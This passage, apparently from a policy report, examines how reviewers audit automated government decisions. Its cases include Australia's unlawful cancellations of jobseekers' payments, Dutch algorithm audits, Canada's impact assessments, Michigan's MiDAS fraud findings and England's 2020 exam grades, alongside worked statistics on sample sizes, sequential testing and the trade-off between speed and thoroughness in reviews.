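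The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The commonly quoted figure of 964 is the number of people affected, some of whom lost their payments more than once. If the cancellations were spread evenly, there were about 36 a month, including over 100 during the wait from the end of March to July. After the July pause, the software cancelled the payments of another 45 people under a different section of the law.

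### What the investigations established

Every cancellation under that section lacked the same step, so the Ombudsman didn't need a sample to find them unlawful. The finding covered all 985, including any that an official would have made anyway.

To assess accuracy, DEWR reviewed the cases and judged whether each person would have kept their payments under a lawful decision. By 1 December 2025 it had made 651 recommendations for compensation, worth A$936,124.80 in total, or about A$1,438 each. By its own assessment, roughly two-thirds of the cancellations were wrong as well as unlawful. An independent reviewer might have reached a higher figure, since DEWR was judging its own error and the records were several years old. DEWR defended its approach by saying that the compensation scheme requires it to establish each person's actual loss. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair because people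 had to find old evidence to dispute a refusal, and had to claim separately for further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money.

The results were also unequal. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments unlawfully, but on average 16% of the people using providers' services. If the two figures are comparable, a First Nations jobseeker was about four and a half times as likely as any other jobseeker to lose a payment unlawfully: (46 ÷ 16) ÷ (54 ÷ 84) ≈ 4.5. The software cancelled every payment that reached the final step, so the gap must have arisen earlier, perhaps in who received demerits, whom Services Australia judged capable or whose excuses officials accepted. To find out where, a reviewer would need the First Nations share of people at each stage.

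Some of the Ombudsman's most useful evidence on how well the agencies ran the system comes from those earlier stages. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone, and overturned 27% of them. Unlike an appeal rate, this figure includes decisions that nobody challenged. Carelessness by providers may not explain every reversal. When Services Australia assessed 3,820 people between July and September 2024, it judged 51% of them incapable of meeting their requirements, mostly because they disclosed new information. But the Ombudsman also found that providers passed on generic records with little detail, so the outcome could depend on how readily a person told a stranger about an illness or a family crisis. In one of four recorded interviews that investigators watched, the official imposed a penalty without mentioning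 the right to a review, though four recordings are too few to show how often this happens.

Some of the software's other defects put people in the Penalty Zone too early or kept them there too long. When DEWR repaired two defects, it created a third, which produced 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR had repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such defects. A consultant's review of the same system, finished in June 2025, also found that its logic did not match the law.

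The investigation's main scope left out a much larger group, people whose payments were cancelled under section 42AM of the same Act. That section lets the department cancel a suspended payment if the person doesn't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of a notice. The Ombudsman's second report acknowledges concerns about these cancellations and cites a Guardian article that reported more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. DEWR's October 2025 *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* cites data in which a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. Many may therefore have lost nothing, which matters for compensation but does not affect whether the cancellations were lawful.

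### Recommendations and repairs

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations in August 2025 and eight more in December. The most urgent was to keep the cancellations on hold until DEWR had corrected the errors and put lawful procedures and software in place. Others called for continuing checks of the software against the law, to find future faults, and a plan for repairing large errors. The December report also recommended decision letters with proper reasons and, ideally, five days for people in the Penalty Zone to respond before an automatic suspension. The agencies accepted the August recommendations, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts the December recommendations that apply to the department.

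One recommendation was to comply with the 2022 Act, which already required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted the framework but delayed issuing it after the Robodebt royal commission, to wait for government-wide rules on automation. The Ombudsman answered that DEWR could have issued the safeguards and revised them later. According to DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*, they were still in draft in late October 2026, four and a half years after the Act began.

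Other changes came faster. By October 2025 DEWR had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for missed obligations. Even a pause needed checking, because DEWR was holding back cancellations manually, and in February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened people with a penalty DEWR had stopped the previous July. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reported A$44 million in new funding for repairs, largely for human decision-makers. In August 2026 DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the two agencies now had a protocol setting out who must consult whom when the law changes.

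On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted section 42AM cancellations, along with suspensions for refusing work. It also began inviting more people to claim compensation. It expects the remaining penalties, including the cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's investigation, to resume in early 2027. Duggan has said he will restart a penalty only once he is satisfied that the process and software comply with the law. This means the head of the department judges the department's own repairs. An outside reviewer could test them by running the case of the late arrival through the new process and checking whether an official really has to make a choice.

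### A fixed test for nine Dutch algorithms

While the Ombudsman traced one fault through one system, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the country's public spending, applied the same test to several systems. The court's earlier report, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), had concluded that the algorithms it examined were not black boxes and recommended that the government set concrete quality requirements. The government had no framework of basic requirements, so the court developed one in consultation with government organisations and used it to audit nine algorithms.

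The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms met every basic requirement. One matched traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, another checked benefit payments, and the third helped decide, partly automatically, whether people were medically fit to drive, so a system with serious consequences could pass. The other six failed for various reasons. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced its algorithm for assessing passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the results were correct. The bodies that handled housing benefit, state pensions and Covid support for businesses had weak IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

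A fixed framework lets auditors compare a police system with a pension system, and agencies know in advance what they have to show. But the audit covered only nine selected algorithms, so its results don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. The framework is also better at finding missing safeguards than wrong decisions. An agency with excellent control over staff access may still be applying last year's law, and a missing safeguard doesn't necessarily mean that payments are wrong. The auditors warned that switching an algorithm off carries risks too. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

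In October 2024 the court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published a wider survey of AI in central government. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that the court had found 433 systems in use or being tested, about half of them without a proper risk assessment. Only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. The court also saw an incentive for agencies not to classify their systems as high risk, since this would let them avoid the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act.

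The Algemene Rekenkamer has since examined another police algorithm, iTrechter. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), from June 2026, records the auditors' answers to questions from the Dutch parliament's digital affairs committee. The auditors said the police used objective information to justify the characteristics in the profiles they had examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts one group at a disadvantage. The police may have fixed the algorithm from the 2022 audit, but if so, they had not applied the lesson to iTrechter.

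### Canada's assessment before launch

The Australian and Dutch reviewers looked at systems already in use, while Canada tries to find problems before launch. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before it launches a system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the safeguards. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from minor, easily reversed effects to very serious, permanent ones. Systems at the second level or above need a peer review, and those at the fourth need at least two reviewers. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Since amendments in 2023, the department has also had to publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch.

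The department answers the questionnaire itself and chooses its reviewers. Because a higher score brings more duties, it has a reason to understate the risk. Dutch agencies have a similar reason under the AI Act. Published assessments alone are weak evidence of compliance, because when a system has none, the department may have ignored the directive or the system may fall outside it. The directive originally covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer would need an inventory of systems in use, like the one the Dutch auditors compiled.

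An assessment before launch would probably have missed the Australian fault. In 2018 the law still used the word "must", so automatic cancellation would have looked correct. Canadian departments have to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. In Australia the law changed while the system's functions stayed the same, so only a scheduled update that began with the current statute would have caught the error.

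## How many decisions a reviewer must check

Canada's published assessments describe a system's safeguards, but a reviewer has to check actual decisions to learn how often the system goes wrong. There are usually too many decisions to check them all. In a hypothetical scheme where software recommends who should get a heating allowance, officials might sign off 2,000 decisions a week, or 104,000 a year. A reviewer needs to check far fewer files to show that errors happen than to measure how common they are.

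### Finding at least one error

Suppose a share *p* of the decisions is wrong and the reviewer draws files at random. Each file has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that *n* files are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer must check 59 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer must check 299. Engineers use the same formula to test products, and Process Excellence Network rounds the second figure to 300. Some auditors accept less certainty. HUD OIG (2011), the US housing department's inspector general, allows 90% confidence, which would cut the 59 files to 45.

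GAO's *Statistical Sampling* calls this discovery sampling. A reviewer needs fewer files from a small population because each file is a larger share of it. In GAO's example, 225 files are enough to detect a 1% error rate in a population of 500. For a single week of the heating scheme, the same calculation gives about 277 files instead of 299.

If all 59 files are correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, but there could still be almost 100 wrong decisions a week. If one file is wrong, that proves errors happen and is a good reason to check more files. GAO goes too far when it concludes that the error rate is then at least as high as the rate the reviewer set out to detect. Its table shows that a sample of 225 files from 500 has a 45% chance of including an error even when only one of the 500 is wrong, a rate of 0.2%.

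The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses half of them sees errors in only 2.5% of files when the true rate is 5%, and so must check 119 files instead of 59.

### Estimating the error rate

To estimate the error rate within a margin *e*, again with 95% confidence, the reviewer needs

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. At an error rate of 5%, a margin of plus or minus 3 percentage points requires checking about 203 files, and a margin of 1 point requires about 1,825. Cutting the margin to a third multiplies the number of files by nine. If each file takes two hours, one person would need about ten weeks to check 203 files and about two years to check 1,825.

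Whether a reviewer needs the extra precision depends on how the estimate will be used. Under a 2025 US law, states whose error rate in food assistance exceeds 6% must pay part of the cost of benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). A state with an estimate of 5%, plus or minus 3 points, could not tell whether its error rate exceeded 6%. But the same estimate would be enough to show that a scheme was less accurate than the 99.9% its managers believed.

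The formula requires a guess at *p*, the rate the reviewer is trying to measure. GAO suggests asking experts or the agency, and raising the agency's figure by 10 to 20 points if it looks too low. A reviewer with no estimate can assume 50%, the rate that requires the most files. A 3-point margin then requires checking 1,068 files.

When errors are few, the margin is also wider above the estimate than below it. If 10 of the 203 files (4.9%) are wrong, the estimated range for the error rate is about 2.4% to 8.9%, or about 50 to 180 wrong decisions a week in the heating scheme. This range comes from an exact calculation of the kind that NIST, the US standards institute, describes for small numbers of failures.

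The reviewer could collect the 1,825 files by drawing 35 a week for a year, but this would give an average error rate for the whole year. If a software update raised the error rate from 5% to 30% for the last four weeks, that average would rise only to about 7%. The reviewer would find the fault by sorting the files by date, since about 42 of the last 140 would be wrong.

### Stopping early

Sometimes the reviewer only has to choose between two actions, such as leaving the scheme running or stopping it, and doesn't need a precise estimate. Wald (1945) set out a rule for checking cases one at a time until the evidence is strong enough to decide, in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*.

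Suppose an error rate of 2% would be acceptable in the heating scheme and 10% would not. The reviewer accepts a 5% risk of condemning a scheme with a 2% rate, and the same risk of clearing one with a 10% rate. After each file, the reviewer divides the probability of the results so far at a 10% error rate by their probability at a 2% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 5 (0.10/0.02), and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.918 (0.90/0.98).

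RAC, a reliability centre at the US defence department, gives the stopping limits as (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α and β are the two risks. If both risks are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Two errors in the first two files raise the ratio to 25, so the reviewer stops and concludes that a 10% error rate fits better than 2%. If every file is correct, the ratio falls to about 0.051 at the 35th file, just below 1/19, and the reviewer concludes that 2% fits better.

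Most runs are less tidy. If the first six files are correct and the seventh is wrong, the ratio is 3.0. Five more correct files bring it down to about 2.0, an error at file 13 takes it up to 9.8, and another at file 17 takes it to 38, which ends the test. Working out the limits in advance spares the reviewer the arithmetic:

| Errors so far | Conclude 10% if the latest error comes | Conclude 2% once the total checked reaches |
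|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 files |
| 1 | – | 55 files |
| 2 | within the first 5 files | 75 files |
| 3 | within the first 25 files | 95 files |

The test needs about 31 files on average if the true rate is 10% and 52 if it is 2%, according to Wald's approximation, and slightly more in practice. A fixed-size sample with the same two risks would need about 82 files, or 95 with a correction for small numbers, according to the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. An agency that retrieves files in batches can use a simpler version called double sampling, in which the reviewer draws a second batch only if the first is inconclusive.

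The test has only two possible results, one for each error rate the reviewer named. If the true rate is 5%, the test will still eventually end with one of those results. At that rate, 35 files in a row would be correct about 17% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the rate is as low as 2%.

The arithmetic also treats errors as independent. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard, covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, but errors in an office often share a cause. If the first two files come from the same official on the same morning, errors in both may come from a single misunderstanding. Drawing files at random from the whole scheme reduces this problem.

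### Random files and small groups

The reviewer needs a complete list of decisions to draw a random sample, and should pick from it without the agency's help. GAO gives the example of estimating the average weight of its male employees from a year-old list. The result would describe last year's staff, however many men the evaluators weighed. In the heating scheme, a list of people who now receive the allowance would leave out everyone the agency refused.

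Complaint files, like appeals, give a misleading error rate because the people who complain are not typical. Suppose 100 of the week's 2,000 decisions are wrong, and 30 of the people who received them complain, along with 20 people whose decisions were right. Then 60% of the complaint files contain an error, compared with 5% of all files. Complaints are still useful for finding the kinds of fault a system has, and a reviewer can read them first to learn what to check in the random files.

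A random sample may contain very few people from a small group. If 5% of applicants for the heating allowance use an interpreter, a sample of 203 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten files are correct, the error rate for people who use interpreters could be as high as 26%. To detect a 5% error rate in this group, the reviewer needs 59 of its files. A general sample would have to include about 1,180 files to yield that many, so drawing a separate sample from the group takes much less work.

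The reviewer must then weight the two groups when combining their results. Suppose 12 of the 59 interpreter files are wrong, and 8 of the 203 files from everyone else. Simply adding them gives 20 errors in 262 files, or 7.6%, which overstates the overall rate because the reviewer deliberately checked so many interpreter files. Giving the interpreter group its true weight of 5% produces an overall rate of about 4.8%. More complicated designs need expert help, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) says auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist when they apply complex statistical concepts.

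### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

A larger sample does not correct a bad standard. In GAO's example, if the scale is off by a pound, weighing every man in the building still gives the wrong average. Similarly, if the agency's guidance misstates the law, a reviewer of the heating scheme who counts every decision that matches the guidance as correct will misjudge decisions, however many they check.

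The reviewer has to write down the standard for a correct decision before opening any files. A refusal may be right on the documents the agency held but wrong on the applicant's real income. The agency may also have reached the right result without the legal authority to do so. The reviewer can record a separate finding under each standard, but must not switch standards partway through the review.

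Judgement cases also need at least two assessors who don't see each other's answers. Suppose two assessors read the same 200 files. One marks 12 as wrong and the other marks 10, with 6 files marked by both. They agree on only 6 of the 16 files that either thought wrong, even though they agree on 190 of the 200 files overall and find similar error rates of 6% and 5%. With that much disagreement, the reviewer should clarify the standard and have a third person settle the disputed files before paying for a bigger sample.

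### One fault, many matching cases

A reviewer can assess some faults without sampling decisions. If parliament raises the income limit for the heating allowance from £30,000 to £32,000 and nobody updates the software, one test application with an income of £31,000 proves the fault, and the code shows that it affects every application in that range. A database search can then list the people the software wrongly ruled out. This is how the Commonwealth Ombudsman could treat all 985 automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments as unlawful without estimating how many were affected.

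Any errors or gaps in the agency's records will carry over to the list, and some people on it may have been ineligible for another reason. The reviewer still needs a random sample to find faults nobody has suspected.

### Michigan's recheck of its fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually checked nearly all its fraud findings from the period when it used software called MiDAS. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS identified fraud by benefit claimants and assessed penalties, often with no official involved. Michigan Public (2016) reported in May 2016 that the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from people's wages or tax refunds. At the time, congressman Sander Levin was calling for a review of every finding.

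Levin released the first results that December. According to the Associated Press (2017), the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 20,965, or 93%. It finished in August 2017, two years after it had stopped issuing automated findings and 15 months after Levin's call. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count as 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. According to SBAM, a small-business association, it overturned 43,928 findings in all, or about 70%.

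The University of Michigan (2024) still gives 93% as the level the system's error rate reached, although that figure describes only the first batch. If those cases all belonged to the computer-only group, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest of that group. The first batch contained more than 22,000 cases but overstated the group's reversal rate by 8 points, presumably because the agency had not chosen the cases at random. A random sample of 545 would have come within 3 points of the true rate.

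Detecting the problem would have taken even less work, because at a reversal rate of 85%, two random files from the computer-only group had a 98% chance of including at least one bad finding. In this case, the problem was also visible in appeals. In February 2016 the state's auditor general found that only 8% of appeals over computer-determined fraud had ended with the finding upheld.

The gap between 85% and 44% shows why the two groups needed separate samples. It suggests that investigators helped, although the software may have sent them different kinds of cases. Their check was still poor, because 44% of the fraud findings they reviewed were later reversed.

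The result also depends heavily on what "wrong" means. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so only the fraud finding was wrong. Some other reversals meant only that the agency could not prove its case. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that 72% of the reversals in one phase involved wages averaged over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Once it had identified this fault, the agency could have searched for every case that relied on averaging.

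The agency could not have identified everyone it had to repay by checking only a sample. The full recheck led to more than $20.8 million in refunds, though about 500 people had still not claimed theirs in February 2019, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A separate $20 million settlement for people harmed by the system did not receive final court approval until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

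A later audit of the same agency checked a much smaller sample of 25 misrepresentation cases and found missing or inaccurate penalties in 84% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. If the auditors drew the cases at random, the true rate was probably between 64% and 95%. That estimate is imprecise, but even the low end is bad enough to act on. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) replied that MiDAS lacked programming for many of the fraud issues specific to pandemic benefits.

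Michigan's health department now uses an AI tool to check food assistance cases before paying benefits. An official told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had made 17,500 checks in three months, and that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. The number of checks doesn't show that the tool works, because a tool that misreads a rule can repeat the same mistake across many cases. To provide evidence, the department could have staff who haven't seen the tool's results check a random sample of cases it flagged and another of cases it passed. They could also check extra files from the groups the ACLU named.

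## Speed against thoroughness

Michigan would need weeks to check random samples of its food assistance cases, and its AI tool would keep screening claims in the meantime. If a tool like this is faulty, each week of review allows more wrong decisions. But a reviewer who hurries may miss the fault, get the wrong part repaired or mistakenly declare the system sound. The last mistake is especially harmful because it gives officials a reason to dismiss the next complaint.

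### A model of delay and error

In the hypothetical heating allowance scheme, officials sign off 2,000 decisions a week, of which 5%, or 100, are wrong. Suppose a single software fault causes all these errors, and the agency will replace the software in 104 weeks. If nobody finds the fault before then, it will cause 10,400 wrong decisions. These numbers, and those for the two reviews below, are invented.

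One review takes 4 weeks and has a 60% chance of finding the fault. The other takes 40 weeks and has a 95% chance. In both cases the agency repairs the fault as soon as reviewers find it.

The 4-week review allows 400 errors if it succeeds and the full 10,400 if it fails. The expected number is

0.60 × 400 + 0.40 × 10,400 = 240 + 4,160 = 4,400

For the 40-week review, it is

0.95 × 4,000 + 0.05 × 10,400 = 3,800 + 520 = 4,320

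The short and long reviews result in almost the same total number of errors, but nearly all the errors under the short review come from the chance of missing the fault, while most under the long review come from waiting.

Now suppose both reviews start on the same day and the agency acts on the short one if it succeeds. If it fails, the agency waits for the long one, which leaves 4,320 expected errors as before:

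0.60 × 400 + 0.40 × 4,320 = 240 + 1,728 = 1,968

This assumes that the long review misses only 5% of the faults that the short one missed. That is generous, because a fault that escapes a quick check is probably harder to find. In the worst case, the short review also misses every fault that the long review misses. The long review would then find only 35 of every 40 faults left over, and the total would rise to 2,160, still half the figure for the long review alone.

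The ranking of the two single reviews depends on how long the software will stay in use:

| Weeks until the agency replaces the software | Errors with the 4-week review | Errors with the 40-week review | Errors with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2,320 | 4,060 | 1,864 |
| 104 | 4,400 | 4,320 | 1,968 |
| 208 | 8,560 | 4,840 | 2,176 |

The short review is better if the software has less than about 102 weeks left, and the long one is better if it has more. The error rate doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling it doubles every figure in the table.

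Running both reviews helps only if the agency treats the short one's result with caution. If the short review finds nothing by week 4 and the agency takes that as clearance to cancel the long review, the expected total goes back to 4,400 errors. Canceling after a repair is also risky, because the repair may be the wrong one. Suppose the short review has a 50% chance of leading to the right repair and a 10% chance of leading to the wrong one. The agency should then expect 2,968 errors if it cancels the long review after any repair, compared with 2,360 if it lets the long review finish.

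### What interim protection changes

An agency can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause. It can pause the software, let officials override it, or stop acting on its adverse results. Suppose a protection starts after the first week and prevents 80% of the errors until the review ends. During the 40-week review there would be 100 errors in the first week and 20 in each of the other 39, or 880 in all. If the reviewers miss the fault, the agency lifts the protection and another 6,400 errors follow. The expected total is

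0.95 × 880 + 0.05 × 7,280 = 836 + 364 = 1,200

Protection therefore cuts the long review's total from 4,320 to 1,200, but the short review's only from 4,400 to 4,160, because it reduces the harm caused by waiting but not the harm caused by missing the fault. If both reviews run and protection stays in place until one succeeds or both end, the expected total is 576.

A complete pause causes more delay than any other form of protection. To avoid 100 wrong decisions a week, the heating scheme would have to delay 1,900 correct ones. After 39 weeks, 78,000 applications would be waiting. If the office could then decide 2,500 a week while 2,000 new ones arrived, it would need three years to clear the backlog. Some services already have long queues. About 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in Australia in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged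 care single assessment system*, and a pause would have lengthened that queue.

Stopping only the refusals avoids a queue but costs money. Suppose the software refuses 500 people a week, of whom 400 are ineligible, and the allowance is worth £10 a week. Paying everyone for 39 weeks would send about £3.1 million to ineligible people. It would also replace 100 wrong refusals a week with 400 wrong payments, so it makes sense only if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong payment, which may be the case in winter.

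An override is cheaper, but two officials may treat identical applicants differently. The Australian government removed overrides from its aged care assessments to get consistent results, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* in the Hindustan Times. Officials can also overturn so many correct results that the error rate rises. An agency that allows overrides during a review should record the reason for each one and check a sample of them.

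### Arguments for speed

Some harm is irreversible. An agency can pay a missed heating allowance later, but it cannot undo an illness that began in a cold flat. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait for home care that an algorithm had set. Cases like his are a strong reason to protect people quickly but a weaker reason to reach a quick verdict, because an agency can suspend a harmful decision before anyone knows why the software produced it.

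An agency may also update its software several times in 40 weeks, so the reviewers may end up describing a version that nobody uses. In the model, early replacement of the software favours the short review. But an update may leave the fault in place, and people harmed by the old version still need their money back. Reviewers can keep their work relevant by copying the software and its data on the first day and asking the agency to log every later change.

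*Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a study for the UK think tank the Institute for Government, finds that the ministers who start an inquiry are rarely still in post to carry out its recommendations. During the seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, the UK had five prime ministers, and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded* argues, more cynically, that announcing an inquiry lets a government put off the hardest questions until the public has largely stopped watching. A faster report would help, as would a published deadline for the government's reply, which would also apply to the next minister and would not shorten the investigation.

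### Arguments for depth

A hurried reviewer may test the software only against its own specification and so miss a legal fault. Australian officials tested the software that cancelled jobseekers' payments this way, and a four-week review that repeated their tests would have cleared it. But a lawyer who read the current Act could have seen in minutes that "must" had become "may", so finding the fault required the right expert more than extra time. Real disputes about what a statute means take longer, but reviewers can report before they are resolved. Under its investigations policy, the Commonwealth Ombudsman can report that a legal question remains open and recommend that the agency get outside advice.

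Giving officials a fair chance to answer criticism before a report comes out also takes time. In UK inquiries, lawyers call this step Maxwellisation. The inquiry sends a warning letter to each person it may criticise. That person can consult lawyers, ask for an extension and send a detailed reply, which the inquiry must then consider. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* lists this among the causes of delay.

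A short review can avoid much of this by reporting on the software first and leaving the conduct of individuals until later. The agency still needs a chance to reply, but its engineers can correct a factual error in days. McKee and colleagues describe the Dutch Safety Board, which runs short investigations whose legal purpose is to prevent a recurrence or limit its consequences. But a review limited to the software may not reveal who ignored a warning, which matters if the same managers will run the repaired system.

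The last argument for thoroughness is credibility. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) treats uncovering the truth as an inquiry's primary purpose, on which all its other aims depend. In the Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of people who ran local branches. Several investigations failed to establish what had gone wrong, and the victims campaigned for a public inquiry. Paul Scully, the minister responsible at the time, wanted one without statutory powers "purely and simply for speed". The government later had to convert the inquiry into a statutory one with the power to compel evidence, and McKee and colleagues say that such conversions cause delay.

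An inquiry can be credible without taking years. The Bichard Inquiry of 2004 examined how a school caretaker who murdered two girls had passed his employment checks. It had no statutory powers and took eight months. McKee and colleagues rank it among the most effective UK inquiries.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 Covid closed schools across the UK, and ministers cancelled that summer's exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades instead. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students within each grade (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020). For most classes, the model then calculated how many of each grade to award, based on the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment, and assigned them by rank. If the model allotted one fail to a class of 20, the student ranked last failed, even if the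 teacher had predicted a C.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and the model had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. On 17 August the government dropped the model and used the teachers' grades instead. The other three UK nations also abandoned their models that month. Because universities decide on places as soon as results come out, even a four-week review would have come too late for many students.

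The government could act this fast because the problem was easy to see and a replacement was ready. Each disputed result could be compared with a teacher's grade, and officials already held a full set of those grades. The Australian jobseekers whose payments the software cancelled had no second answer to compare with the software's, and the fault lasted more than two years. The exam case is therefore a stronger argument for protecting people quickly than for diagnosing faults quickly.

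The replacement grades had a drawback too. Some schools had submitted grades very different from their past results, so students with cautious teachers probably lost out to those with generous ones.

On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's regulator of official statistics, for a "measured review" of the models used to award exam grades and how the exam regulators had developed them. The office agreed within days, but ruled out examining individual results or recommending a better way to award grades, according to the Press Association's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020). Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reported that the office planned to publish its review in September. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical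 models* gives the publication date as 2 March 2021, 28 weeks after the office announced the review. By then the education secretary had decided how England would award the next year's grades, promising to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

The extra months produced a better diagnosis. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the exam regulators had checked the results mostly in aggregate. People had reviewed few individual grades before results day because the regulators expected appeals to catch the mistakes. The reviewers thought it predictable that the media would focus on students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual could have found these students in advance by sorting the results by the gap between predicted and awarded grades. The reviewers also found that too few outside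 statisticians had challenged the methods.

The exam regulators' own analyses showed that the gaps between groups had not widened, although many people believed that the models had put poorer students at a disadvantage. Someone hurrying to repair the model in August might have acted on that belief and adjusted it for social class without adding individual checks. The analyses covered whole groups, however, and cannot show that a strong student at a school with weak past results got a fair grade.

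The review left other questions unanswered because of its remit, not because it ran out of time. The office could not judge whether the models complied with other legal frameworks, and it chose not to judge how well each regulator had performed. It also worried that the backlash would discourage public bodies from using statistical models at all.

### How long inquiries take, and what follows

Public inquiries are usually much larger than a review of one decision system, but they provide the best record of what happens when a government chooses thoroughness over speed. According to the Institute for Government, completed UK inquiries launched since 1990 took just over three years on average. The shortest took 45 days and the longest more than 13 years. Recent inquiries have been slower, with the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report*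 (2025) giving an average of nearly five years for statutory inquiries that reported in the previous five years. A three-year review of the heating scheme would end a year after the agency had replaced the software.

Much of this time adds little depth. Setting up took a third of the time spent on the inquiries into Edinburgh's trams and the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years to reach its first public hearing, partly because of a dispute with the Metropolitan Police over disclosure. The Grenfell inquiry held almost 400 days of public evidence sessions, compared with 16 for the Bichard inquiry. On average, statutory inquiries take twice as long as others, but governments also tend to use them for the largest subjects. McKee and colleagues conclude that scope and purpose matter as much as legal form. In New Zealand, which has reformed its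 system, inquiries now take 18 months on average, according to the Institute for Government.

A long inquiry does not guarantee change. Lawyers for the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining the murders of babies at an English hospital, checked what had happened to the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries. McKee and colleagues report that only 302 of more than 1,400, about a fifth, had been adopted. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed changes that hospitals made without announcing them, and the total includes recommendations that governments may have had good reason to reject. The inquiry published an updated version in February 2026 with notes from the health department and NHS England.

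Recommendations that a government has accepted are a fairer test. In 2024 an expert panel working for Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee looked at patient safety recommendations that ministers had accepted at least nine years earlier, and rated progress as requiring improvement. The National Audit Office had earlier found that departments could not show they had consistently monitored what followed from inquiries, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government spent £200m+ on inquiries but their impact is unclear*. These findings cast doubt on the model's assumption that the agency repairs a fault as soon as reviewers find it, but they don't compare short inquiries with long ones, so they don't show whether faster reports lead to more action.

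### A staged review

A staged review combines early protection, a quick check and a full evaluation. The timetable below would suit the heating scheme. A larger system might need more time. In either case, whoever commissions the review should publish the dates in the terms of reference before work starts.

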